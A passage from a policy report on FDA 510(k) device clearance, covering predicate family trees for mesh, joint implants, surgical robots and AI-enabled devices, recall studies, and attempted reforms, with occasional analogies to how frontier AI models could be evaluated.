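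A mesh descended from a faulty one may not have the same fault. A manufacturer might cite a recalled mesh for its weave but use a different material, and Zargar and Carr accept that it is hard to measure how far flaws pass from one device to the next. They still call the process "not fit for purpose" and want clinical data for implants such as mesh. They also suggest that the FDA publish full family trees so that manufacturers and researchers can quickly check for ancestors that had problems. This would be useful even if the FDA didn't change how it reviews devices.

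### Hips and knees

Two later studies applied the method to joint implants and found even denser networks. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 hip devices from 1976 to 2020. *The Complex Process of Using the Interconnected Knee Arthroplasty Device Clearance Pathway* (Zhu, Ying and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,220 knee devices, all but six of them cleared through 510(k). Each study also examined the ancestry of the devices the FDA cleared in the most recent year.

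| Study | Recent devices traced | Most descendants of any one device | Recent devices with an ancestor recalled over its design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh (Zargar and Carr) | 74 | 183 | 12 (16%) |
| Hips (*The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval*) | 51 | 242 | 32 (63%) |
| Knees (Zhu and colleagues) | 30 | 146 | 25 (83%) |

Large families account for much of the high percentages in the last column. The 30 recent knee devices had an average of 43 ancestors each. Manufacturers had recalled 30 of the 1,214 cleared knee devices, or about 2.5%, over the design of the implant. If those recalls had fallen at random, a device with 43 ancestors would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of having at least one recalled ancestor. For mesh, with 3 recalled devices among 400 and an average of 39 ancestors, the same calculation gives about one in four. The actual shares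 were 83% for knee devices, somewhat above chance, and 16% for mesh, below chance.

This estimate is rough because the trees overlap and the records are incomplete. Still, it suggests that a recalled device somewhere among dozens of ancestors is close to what one should expect, and is weak evidence against any particular implant. A direct link to a recalled device is stronger evidence, but only 4 of the 30 knee devices cited a predicate recalled over its design. Another 21 were connected to one through intermediate devices.

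Some of the links in the knee study probably matter, and others probably don't. Stryker's Compartmental Knee System, cleared in 2005, was recalled because too many patients needed repeat surgery. It has 78 descendants, including 12 that the FDA cleared between May 2020 and May 2021. The link matters if those devices kept the part of the design that failed. But the ancestors of five new femoral components, which cap the thigh bone, include 16 components for the shin and 4 for the kneecap. A fault in a kneecap component may be irrelevant to a part for the thigh bone.

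Zhu and colleagues note that knee implants have generally performed very well, and that some design recalls may have been for minor problems that the manufacturer then fixed. Patients can therefore do well with products that have complicated predicate histories. The full predicate trees are probably larger than the published ones, because the FDA's database has no predicate information for knee devices cleared before April 1996 and lacks it for about a quarter of those cleared since.

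### A robot with many ancestors

The da Vinci Si, a surgical robot the FDA cleared in 2009, has a different kind of ancestry. The surgeon operates through robotic arms fitted with small instruments. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the FDA's product codes, which group devices with the same intended use and similar technology, because comparing each ancestor's technology by hand would have been slow. A new code along a line of descent suggests the technology or its use has changed.

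The tree contains 50 devices with 15 codes, including instruments that freeze tissue, ultrasonic cutters, an operating table and a surgical sponge. Many devices appear repeatedly because different lines of descent lead back to the same predicates, so the full map has 2,618 entries. Five branches, each mostly one or two kinds of device, meet at a central group of computer-controlled surgical systems. The tree ends with a robot officially described as "endoscope and accessories", although an endoscope is for looking inside the body and the robot also operates on it.

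The study calls such a large advance a "leap" and the intermediate devices that lead up to it "steps". It found that most leaps had come through several predicates, each a modest step from something familiar. A company could therefore seek clearance for a device mainly in order to cite it later. The study raises this only as a possibility, without evidence that anyone did it, but the earlier example shows why the tactic might work. A 17-fold advance triggers a full assessment if it comes in two releases but not if it comes in three.

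Codes are an imperfect measure of change. The FDA might assign a new one for administrative reasons, and the study did not check who had chosen the codes or why. It also did not investigate whether the drift was harmful. The da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall. The study treats some drift as necessary, since manufacturers that could only copy predicates would never improve on them. It proposes using a map of predicates to find where a device departs sharply from its ancestors, and requiring more evidence there, such as a small clinical trial.

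Regulators would need that extra evidence because the existing record is sparse. The same study cites Liebeskind and colleagues, who traced the ancestry of surgical robots and found clinical data in only 7.3% of the clearances and no supporting data in 27.9%.

### Predicates of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices that contain AI come closest to testing how comparison works for software that learns from data. Most are narrow tools, such as programs that look for signs of disease in scans. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had a direct predicate without AI. In radiology, the task that the AI performed often changed along the chain. The researchers consider this a safety concern, although they found few recalls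 that might have involved the AI itself.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, followed the chains task by task for 98 programs that help radiologists read medical images. Of these, 67 only sort urgent cases from less urgent ones, and six only mark possible abnormalities. All 73 matched the functions of their predicates. The other 25 help with diagnosis, and all go back to two products that the FDA had assessed directly, through De Novo. One assessed breast lesions, and the other, OsteoDetect, looked for broken bones.

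Programs with different purposes descend from these two. Transpara, a tool for finding breast cancer, cited OsteoDetect as its predicate and then became the predicate that later programs in its group cited most often. A program for detecting a collapsed lung cited another bone-fracture program. In the other family, a program for detecting bleeding in the brain cited the product for breast lesions, and one for heart disease cited a later breast program that also read ultrasound images. Six of the eight programs that diagnose without also searching for abnormalities had a different clinical function from their predicates, as did four of the programs that do both.

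These chains started with properly examined devices and were only a few steps long. Anchored comparison would not have been enough to prevent the mismatches, because several arose in the first step. The FDA had defined the breast product's category to include any lesion suspected of being cancer, yet it accepted a program for brain bleeding, which is not such a lesion. A numerical margin on accuracy alone would have had a similar weakness, since a program can be as accurate as its predicate while doing a different job.

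This does not prove that the programs are unsafe. FDA reviewers can demand evidence on the new task, and a breast-cancer program may have passed extensive tests on mammograms whatever its predicate did, but outsiders can seldom tell whether it has. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 13 of the 98 programs, and just two of those reported trials that tested a program on new patients. More than half of the clearance summaries did not explain how the developer had determined the correct answers used to test its program.

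Larger surveys find similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found only six that reported a randomised trial. Missing evidence may matter for safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that recalls were more likely among devices with missing clinical study information, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

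Newer AI-enabled devices still depend almost entirely on chains of comparison with earlier devices. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024. They identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 that came through 510(k). These 155 devices cited 141 different predicates, of which 137 had also come through 510(k) and four through De Novo. About a third of the predicates did not use AI.

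The chains are also growing quickly. In 2024, the median predicate for an AI-enabled medical device had been on the market for 2.2 years, compared with an average of 4.5 years for the predicates of the surgical meshes. At 2.2 years per step, a chain gains four or five generations in a decade. The three faulty meshes were on sale for three to five years before their recalls, so an AI-enabled device may well become a predicate before anyone discovers a fault that slow to appear. Frontier AI develops even faster. A developer with a new model every three or four months would get through the seven releases in the earlier example in about two years, roughly the time between one AI-enabled medical device and its predicate.

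## Are devices with troubled predicates recalled more often?

A large enough family tree will contain a recalled device by chance, so finding one doesn't show that a troubled predicate makes a new device more dangerous. Testing that requires comparing devices that cite recalled predicates with devices that don't. Two teams published such comparisons in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023, and a third followed in 2024. All three found more recalls among devices with recalled predicates, but none could show that the predicate caused the later recall.

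### Starting from the most serious recalls

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had cited a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Manufacturers had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 newer devices, and 50 of the 104 were predicates for at least one newer device that had a Class I recall.

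The researchers then built a comparison group of matched predicates with no Class I recall. The risk of a Class I recall was 6.4 times as high for devices cleared on the basis of a recalled predicate as for devices in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is wide (3.59 to 11.40), but even its lower end is a large difference.

The 44.1% is the share of recalled devices that had a recalled predicate, because the researchers sampled only devices with Class I recalls. It doesn't measure how common such predicates are among all cleared devices, or the chance that a device with one will fail. If the ratio of 6.4 applied to every cleared device, the share among recalled devices would reach 44% when only about 11% of all devices had a recalled predicate.

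Only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals* described the 44.1% as devices whose predicates had "known safety issues", but in most cases the issues were not yet known at clearance. FDA reviewers could have acted on the earlier recalls, and FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say* quotes a JAMA editorial that called the sixfold risk "a critical weakness in the current 510(k) process". In the other cases, checking the predicate's record at clearance would have found no recall.

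Later recalls still suggest that related devices tend to fail together, but some of these paired recalls may come from a single discovery. If a company finds a fault in a part it uses in both the old and new versions of a product, it may recall both at once, and the newer version then counts as a recalled device with a recalled predicate.

The FDA replied that people should consider the "less than 150" recalls over five years in the context of more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway (Herper, 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). This is a fair point about scale, since Class I recalls are rare, but it does not address the finding that the risk was concentrated in certain families. Diana Zuckerman, a critic of the pathway who heads the National Center for Health Research, drew the opposite conclusion, that the problem was "relatively easy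 to identify".

### What happens across all cleared devices

In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, without selecting them by outcome. They used a program to extract the devices' predicates from public documents, then checked which devices had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. A Class II recall is for a device that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that has only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Manufacturers had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%.

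Most devices (93.9%) cited no predicate with an ongoing recall, while 4.3% had one ongoing recall among their predicates and 0.8% had three or more. Devices with three or more were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices with none, a gap equal to about 81% of the average recall rate. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points, so the true gap could be modest or very large.

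The group is also small, at about 280 devices, so a gap of 9.3 points amounts to roughly 26 extra recalls out of 4,007. Even if the predicates caused all the extra recalls, removing this risk would barely change the overall recall rate.

Everhart and colleagues also found that devices citing newer predicates had more recalls. When a device's newest predicate was one standard deviation older, its chance of a recall was 0.78 points lower. This counts against Shapiro's favourable view of young predicates. The research team's explanation, in Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), is that people know less about the safety of a recent product. Devices with more predicates also had more recalls, by 1.25 points per standard deviation. This may be because combining features from several devices can affect safety in unexpected ways, as may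 have happened with the ASR XL hip.

These associations come from a study that its authors call exploratory. The two JAMA teams drew different lessons. MedTech Dive reported that Kadakia and colleagues wanted stronger safeguards against problematic predicates, while Everhart and colleagues said regulators would need to weigh several factors before changing the rules.

A third study partly solves the timing problem. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, trained a statistical model to predict recalls for about 31,900 devices submitted from 2008 to 2020, using only information the FDA would have had when the manufacturer applied. Devices that were later recalled had an average of 1.22 Class II recalls among their predicates, compared with 0.39 for the other devices. Recent predicate recalls were a stronger warning than old ones, perhaps because manufacturers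 had already fixed the older faults. As in the JAMA study, devices with newer predicates had more recalls.

Given one device with a recall and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the one with the recall about 76% of the time. That is useful for choosing which applications to examine closely, but many individual predictions would be wrong. The researchers tested the model on randomly chosen devices from the same years, which is easier than predicting the future. In *RecallRisk-BERT* (Atalay and Yigit-Sert, 2026), the best-known comparison model, which classified the severity of existing recalls, scored 0.86 out of 1 on randomly chosen records but only 0.36 when trained on older records and tested on newer ones. That task was different, so the drop is only a warning that models of this kind may do worse on future data.

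### Is the predicate to blame?

The simplest explanation is that new devices copy design flaws from their predicates. The studies are consistent with this, but they mostly count recalls and do not check whether the same fault appeared in both devices. According to Medical Xpress, Everhart and colleagues found that predicate recalls categorized as "miscellaneous" were associated with one of the largest increases in risk. This fits the explanation poorly, because if copied designs explained most of the pattern, one would expect predicate recalls over design to stand out more clearly.

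Some types of product are also riskier than others, and predicates usually come from the same type as the new device. A new ventilator is more likely than a new wheelchair to have both a recalled predicate and a recall of its own, even if its maker copied nothing. Recall rates vary widely between types. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 16.1% of radiology devices but only 2.6% of devices for physical medicine. For Class I recalls among 510(k) devices, the rate was 3.4% in anaesthesia and 0.1% in orthopaedics. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives an overall recall rate of 6.2% for that field.

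A comparison that ignored product type could therefore produce a ratio of 6.4 even without inheritance. Matching helps to the extent that paired predicates are alike in ways that affect recalls. Two predicates from the same specialty may still differ greatly. For example, one might keep a patient breathing while the other only takes measurements.

Product type seems to explain part of the pattern. In the study by Zhalechian and colleagues, devices that sustain or support life made up 6.7% of those with a recall and 2.5% of those without. But the predicates' recalls still helped predict new recalls in a model that also included the device's specialty, its product code and whether it sustained life. These categories are broad, so devices within them probably still differ in risk.

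Closer scrutiny could also produce clusters of recalls. After one serious fault, a manufacturer may test its related products more carefully and doctors may report more problems with them. More faults are then found, even if the products are no worse than others. Zhalechian and colleagues found that US manufacturers made 81% of the devices with a recall but only 70% of those without. They suggest that US companies face more frequent inspections and a different liability system, so more of their defects become known. Scrutiny might likewise expose more defects at companies with a troubled product line.

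These explanations can all be partly right. Which one dominates may not matter much to a reviewer deciding which devices to examine more closely, because a recalled predicate is a useful warning in each case. But it matters a great deal for a rule that forces manufacturers to choose a different predicate. If the danger comes from the type of product, a manufacturer could cite a predicate with a clean record without changing its own device, which would be no safer.

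### Faults that arise in the factory or after a change

Industry advisers object that a recall may have nothing to do with the design the FDA compared. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, interviewed Eric Henry of the law firm King & Spalding, who argued that a Class I recall can result from unforeseen circumstances or from a later change to a sound product. Manufacturers often fix the fault, which makes the predicate safe again. Henry also pointed out that some recalls are only corrections. He still advised manufacturers to keep monitoring their predicates, and those devices' own predicates, for problems.

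Official records give the objection some support. Atalay and Yigit-Sert grouped the causes in 54,165 FDA recall records from 2002 to 2025.

| Reported cause | Share of recall records |
|---|---|
| Unknown, pending or other | 28.8% |
| Design | 27.1% |
| Manufacturing | 14.0% |
| Material | 13.4% |
| Packaging | 6.6% |
| Labelling | 4.6% |
| Human error, regulatory problems and non-design software faults | 5.4% |

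Design is the most common known cause, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the records. Each cause's share also varies with the devices studied and how recalls are counted. Atalay and Yigit-Sert cite Sarkissian's analysis of 871 Class I recalls from 2014 to 2018, in which packaging accounted for 47.4% and design for 13.3%. MedTech Dive reported that design was the most common cause of Class I recalls of heart devices from 2013 to 2022, at about 31%.

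Matching answers part of Henry's objection. If factory faults were random, they would add recalls equally to the descendants of recalled and unrecalled predicates. That would make the ratio smaller, so random faults could not have produced a sixfold difference. But the faults may not be random. If a company with poor quality control uses its own earlier product as a predicate, both devices may fail because the same factory made them. Matching would remove that effect only if the two predicates in each pair came from equally careful manufacturers.

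Henry's point about later changes is harder to answer. A predicate may be recalled because of a change its maker made after the new device copied the original version. The new device would then have a recalled predicate without sharing its fault. Such cases weaken the measured link between recalls of predicates and recalls of the devices based on them, so the effect of copying a faulty design could be larger than the overall figures suggest.

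### What recalls miss

All this research uses recalls to measure harm, but they measure it only roughly. US manufacturers recalled devices 3,934 times in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. All of these recalls were voluntary, and in 96% of them the manufacturer found the problem itself. The FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992. A recall therefore depends on a company noticing a fault and acting on it, so a careful company may have more recalls than a careless one.

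Some companies do not report known problems with their devices. In 2023 an FDA inspector visited the maker of a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia and learned that some blankets had become hot enough to burn skin. The company had not reported the burns, although the law required it to. It began a recall in December 2024, nine months after the FDA sent a warning letter.

Other products cause serious concern without being recalled. Dubin and colleagues cite Essure, a sterilisation implant that Bayer withdrew from sale without a formal recall, and laparoscopic morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body and can spread cancerous cells. The FDA issued warnings and guidance on both products, but neither appears as a failure in a count of recalls.

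Recall class can also be a poor measure of harm. The DePuy ASR hip implant had only a Class II recall, although Dubin and colleagues judge that it did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler from the same year that had a Class I recall. A study limited to Class I recalls, such as Kadakia and colleagues', would count the implant, the best-known failure of device clearance, as an untroubled predicate. Including Class II recalls, as Everhart and colleagues did, captures the implant but also many less serious problems.

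Recalls can therefore understate harm in some families and overstate it in others. Counts of injured patients would be a better measure, but they require something like the joint registries that exposed the problems with the ASR hip, and most types of device have no registry like that.

### Recalls after premarket approval

Premarket approval (PMA) is the closest the device system has to a full assessment, so its recall rate shows how much risk remains after such an assessment. Several early studies reported that 510(k) devices were two to twelve times as likely to be recalled as PMA devices. But Dubin and colleagues followed each device from the date it reached the market and found that PMA devices were more likely to be recalled.

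| Measure | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Cardiovascular devices with any recall | 12.5% (474 of 3,785) | 33.0% (38 of 115) |
| Cardiovascular devices with a Class I recall | 1.8% (70 of 3,785) | 9.6% (11 of 115) |

At any given time on the market, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely to have a first recall as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to have a first Class I recall. Earlier studies had mostly counted recalls without adjusting for the far larger number of 510(k) devices or for time on the market. Some had probably also counted PMA supplements, which are approvals of changes to an existing device, as new devices. One reported nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 original approvals in ten.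 Dividing the same recalls among so many more devices made each one look much safer.

The gap may exist because riskier products need PMA. It persists when only cardiovascular devices are compared, but those also vary widely in risk. The figures do show that a device can pass a direct review of its safety and still have a substantial chance of a serious recall.

Newer data support this. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that Mooghali and colleagues followed 193 high-risk treatment devices that the FDA approved through PMA from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had a serious recall and 10.4% had at least one Class I recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had followed patients for a median of six to nine months, so many faults appeared only after the trials had ended.

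Trial quality may affect the risk of recall. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of the devices tested in a single group of patients with no control group, but only 6.3% of those tested against a concurrent control group. Manufacturers may use weaker designs for devices that are harder to test, so trial design might not explain the whole difference. Most other features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls. Mooghali and colleagues concluded that review before sale cannot replace monitoring afterwards.

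Manufacturers also change devices after approval, through supplements. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50, depending on the type of device, and note that manufacturers often support them with weak clinical data or none. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a lead for implanted defibrillators, had a Class I recall over a change made through a supplement, and the FDA recorded the recall against the original device. A commentary by Caughron and Dhruva, quoted in Citeline's *Study*, found that nearly half of the changes to the purpose of orthopaedic PMA devices had not gone through the supplement route that normally requires new clinical data. Even PMA, the strictest route, therefore allows some chained comparison after the first approval.

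Healio (2024) reported that among heart devices under Class I recall, manufacturers had tested 6.2% of the 510(k) devices in patients before sale, against 85% of the PMA devices. The researchers again sampled only recalled devices. Since the FDA asks for clinical data in fewer than a tenth of 510(k) submissions, one would expect a low figure for 510(k) devices even if testing made no difference to recalls.

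For AI-enabled devices, the evidence points more clearly to a lack of testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls were uncommon, mostly came soon after clearance and mainly involved products without clinical validation. If software faults do appear quickly, a two-year-old predicate may be less worrying for software than for an implant. However, the study had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022, which would make recalls look earlier than they are.

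### Inherited risk is different from drift

A device inherits risk when it resembles a faulty predicate too closely. Drift is a separate problem that occurs when a device differs so much from earlier devices that their record no longer applies to it. An exact copy of a dangerous implant has not drifted, but it has the same fault as the original.

The recall studies offer moderate evidence that risk is inherited, or at least shared by related devices, but little evidence that drift leads to recalls. Zhalechian and colleagues measured how often a device's product code differed from those of its predicates. The average share of predicates with a different code was 21.0% for recalled devices and 19.4% for the rest, and this measure was not among the model's 15 best predictors. However, the codes are too broad to capture many design changes, and the researchers compared devices only with their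 direct predicates. The measure would miss a chain of small changes within one code, so drift could still be harmful.

A narrow margin limits drift, but it doesn't reduce inherited risk and may keep a new product closer to a bad original. Anchored comparison helps more, because someone has examined the comparator directly, but about one in ten of the approved devices that Mooghali and colleagues followed still had a Class I recall. A rule against citing recalled predicates would also miss the many cases in which the predicate was recalled later. Regulators would have to record which products they accepted because of their similarity to each comparator, and re-examine those products if the comparator turned out to be faulty. They would have to do the same when a developer discovers, after releasing an AI model, a dangerous ability that the full assessment missed, because every later model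 that passed for being similar may have that ability too.

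## What was done to repair device clearance, and did it work?

Critics and FDA officials have tried since at least 2011 to make clearance less dependent on weak or outdated comparisons. The FDA could make some repairs with powers it already had, but others needed a new law.

| Repair | First proposed | Who could make it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 510(k) with a new system | 2011 | Congress | Not adopted |
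| Require premarket approval for a risky device type | 1976 | FDA, one type at a time | In use, but slow |
| Bar predicates over ten years old | 2018 | Possibly only Congress | Dropped |
| Use fixed performance criteria | 2018 | FDA, if manufacturers still name a predicate | Covers ten device types |
| Approve future changes in advance | 2019 | Congress, which acted in December 2022 | In use |
| Advise manufacturers on choosing predicates | 2023 | FDA, without binding force | Still a draft in March |

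### The FDA keeps 510(k)

The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) could not reliably screen Class II devices and advised the FDA to spend its limited resources on a replacement, Medical Xpress reported. Jeffrey Shuren, who directed the FDA's device centre, said the same day that the process "should not be eliminated". According to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*, he added that many of the Institute's findings matched changes already under way. The industry's trade group, AdvaMed, also rejected the report.

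The FDA could not have replaced the process alone, because Congress would have had to enact any new pathway, as FDA Law Blog's *IOM Recommends Replacing 510(k) Clearance Process "As Soon As Reasonably Possible"* pointed out. The post also found the Institute's criteria, such as basing the process on risk, too broad to design a process from. The FDA would have had to design a new system and get it through Congress while still reviewing thousands of devices a year.

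Industry opposition had already slowed smaller changes. Before the Institute published its report, Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the FDA was leaving several of its August 2010 proposals for the Institute to consider, often because manufacturers disagreed with them. After the report came out, the FDA rejected the Institute's main recommendation.

Instead, the FDA asked for more evidence within the existing system. The average submission grew from 475 pages in 2009 to 1,185 in 2018, according to *transformative new steps to modernize FDA's 510(k) program* (Gottlieb and Shuren, 2018). Scott Gottlieb was then the FDA's commissioner. Reviewers spent about 32% more time on applications, although the total time to a decision fell. Longer submissions probably contain more testing, but page counts don't measure its quality. The legal standard was still comparison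 with a predicate.

The FDA defends itself in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* by citing a recall rate of less than 2% of 510(k) devices a year, which has stayed low for more than a decade. This is consistent with Dubin and colleagues' finding of a 12.6% chance of recall within nine years, which works out to about 1.5% a year. The FDA can fairly argue that devices became more complex over the same period without more recalls. But a steady rate is weak evidence that the extra paperwork made devices safer.

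### Hips and mesh move to premarket approval

The FDA's strongest remedy is to move a whole type of device into Class III, which also stops manufacturers from citing existing versions as predicates. Gottlieb and Shuren reported that by November 2018 the agency had done this for metal-on-metal hip implants, vaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse and automated external defibrillators.

For hips and mesh, the changes came only after the devices had harmed patients, and the FDA had still not completed either one in 2014, four years after DePuy's worldwide recall. The change for mesh also covered only prolapse repair, so a hernia mesh based on the same earlier devices as a prolapse mesh could still go through 510(k).

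Since 1976 the FDA had made 1,758 devices ineligible as predicates, 84% of them after the start of 2012. The agency had become much more active in disqualifying predicates, but the total was only about 1% of the more than 155,000 devices it had cleared or approved over the same period, according to *Beyond the 510(k)*.

Gottlieb and Shuren admitted that reclassifying devices took too much time and staff to be "a good fit for swift action". Even a milder step, such as requiring new labelling for one type of device, meant writing a new rule. The agency often asked manufacturers to fix problems voluntarily instead, and some could refuse. The two officials wanted faster procedures and said they would discuss proposals with Congress.

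### Are old predicates worse?

In the same 2018 statement, Gottlieb and Shuren proposed steering manufacturers away from old predicates. Nearly 20% of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old. The officials worried that manufacturers who compared new products with outdated ones had little reason to improve their designs, though they did not consider devices cleared this way unsafe. They suggested publishing a list of devices cleared against old predicates, and possibly retiring some of those predicates.

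Shapiro (2019), in *Does the 510(k) Program Need Predicate Modernization?*, replied that this stigmatised an often sensible practice. In a new sample of 200 clearances from 2017 and 2018, 53 cited a predicate over ten years old, but 27 of these also cited a newer one, so only 13% of the sample relied entirely on old predicates. He argued that makers of fast-changing devices already prefer recent predicates because a closer match reduces the data they need to submit.

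Shapiro's oldest example was a 1982 screw system. A company had recalled its 2014 plates for broken hips because screw heads were breaking off. It redesigned the screw and sought clearance again, citing the 2014 device and, for the new screw only, the 1982 system. Tests showed that the new screw was significantly stronger and did not have the fault. Bone screws change slowly, so Shapiro saw no harm in comparing one with a design from 1982.

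Other critics objected to the cut-off itself. Regulatory experts called it arbitrary, according to Medtech Insight's *An FDA Age-Based Predicate Policy Would Be Arbitrary, Reg Experts Complain*, and some thought the plans needed approval from Congress. In January 2019, Gottlieb and Shuren's *latest steps to strengthen FDA's 510(k) program* asked the public whether the agency should take steps that "might require new authority", such as making some older devices ineligible. According to Mulero's *510(k) Modernization* (2019), FDA officials had never publicly acknowledged this possibility before.

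The FDA eventually accepted much of the criticism. In 2023 it explained that an old implant may have years of safety evidence, while recent software is more likely to have modern protection against hacking. The finding that devices with newer predicates had more recalls also suggests that an age limit on predicates could have backfired.

An age limit would not have prevented drift either. Suppose a manufacturer had to cite a 2015 screw that had been cleared by comparison with the 1982 one. The new screw would be further along the same chain, and reviewers would no longer measure the total change since 1982. Gottlieb and Shuren had a good argument that an old comparator can set too low a standard, but replacing it with the latest device in the chain raises the standard only if that device is better.

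### Advice on choosing a predicate

The FDA dropped the age limit in favour of FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft that asks manufacturers to consider a predicate's record. They should prefer one that:

- the FDA cleared using well-established test methods
- has performed at least as safely and as well as expected
- has no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use
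- has had no recall over its design

A manufacturer that can't find such a predicate may still cite a worse one. In *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program*, FDA officials Reddy, Wen and Yang (2023) gave the example of a bone sonometer, a device for assessing bone, whose only valid predicate had been recalled over its design. The manufacturer would disclose the recall in its public summary and describe how it had tested the new device for the same problem. Requiring this is more useful than banning such predicates, since a ban could have stopped the hip-plate company from citing its own faulty device to get a corrected version cleared.

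The advice would also have limited effect, because most of the predicate recalls that Kadakia and colleagues studied came after the FDA had cleared the newer device. Searching injury reports might reveal some of the problems sooner. The draft doesn't change the legal standard, and manufacturers don't have to follow its advice.

Even so, the law firm Covington's *FDA Proposes Significant Shift to 510(k) Process in Draft Guidance* (2023) predicted that the final version of this voluntary guidance would "drastically shift" how manufacturers identify predicates. FDA has not yet issued a final version. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the document on an "under construction" list, below two lists of higher priorities. The FDA's website still marked it as a draft in March 2026, more than seven years after the agency first proposed to change how manufacturers choose predicates.

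### Fixed criteria in place of comparison tests

The Safety and Performance Based Pathway was a more radical idea. The FDA publishes performance criteria and test methods for a type of device, and a manufacturer shows that its product meets all the criteria instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. This works like an absolute threshold, since every device of that type faces the same standard. Small losses cannot build up along a chain of predicates, and the FDA can raise the standard as technology improves.

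Gottlieb and Shuren called the approach "the future of the 510(k) program" and wanted it to become the main route. Shuren predicted in an interview for Medtech Insight's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future?* that many companies would choose it. But when the FDA launched the pathway in January 2019, it had not yet named any eligible device types, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA finalized the first two sets of criteria, for skin electrodes and urinary catheters, in August 2020 (Mezher, 2020, *FDA finalizes first device-specific safety and performance based pathway guidances*).

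The FDA's *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* now covers ten of the agency's more than 1,800 device types, including sutures, bone screws and soft contact lenses. How often it is used is harder to measure. The pathway extends the "abbreviated" 510(k), which relies on guidance and recognised standards. MedDeviceGuide, a trade blog, reports that abbreviated submissions fell from 4% of clearances to about 1% over two decades. If the FDA records the new pathway's submissions as abbreviated, they can make up no more than about 1% of clearances. However, the blog suggests that the pathway has partly replaced abbreviated submissions, in which case the 1% may not include all of the pathway's submissions.

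The FDA has to write criteria for each device type separately and decide what result is good enough. That is feasible for a suture, which has few important properties and a long history. The pathway also excludes any device whose indications differ from its predicate's or whose technology raises different questions of safety, so the devices most likely to drift cannot use it.

Manufacturers using the pathway must still name a predicate, because the law defines clearance as a finding of equivalence. The attorney Bradley Merrill Thompson told the FDA that 510(k) was "the law of the land" and that the agency had no right to create a new system. The FDA could change how manufacturers prove equivalence, but it could not drop the requirement.

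### Approving changes in advance

Software makers have a different problem because they want to update their products often. Ordinarily, the manufacturer decides whether each change is significant enough for a new submission. It can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to sell the device, describing the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without another submission. The agency suggested the idea for AI in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it the authority in December 2022, according to Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*.

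Apple has such a plan for software that checks pulse data from its watch for signs of an irregular heartbeat. The plan sets out a "region of potential changes" to the algorithms, a procedure for checking each change and tests to show that the changed software is still equivalent to version 2.0, the version the FDA cleared. Beacon Biosignals' plan for a program that identifies sleep stages allows the company to change the machine-learning model itself to improve performance.

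Setting bounds in advance can limit the total change across updates, whereas comparing each version only with the previous one does not. Suppose a program detects 94% of cases when the FDA clears it, and each of five updates lowers that by one percentage point. If each update only has to come within two points of the previous version, all five pass and the last detects 89%. If a plan sets a minimum of 92%, the third update fails because it detects only 91%. Apple's plan also uses a fixed comparator, so later versions cannot drift through comparison with one another.

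The FDA also reviews the limits before the manufacturer has invested in a particular update. Once a company has built a new version, it has a commercial reason to find the change insignificant. But the company runs the tests itself, so how well a plan works depends on the quality of those tests and the company's honesty in applying them.

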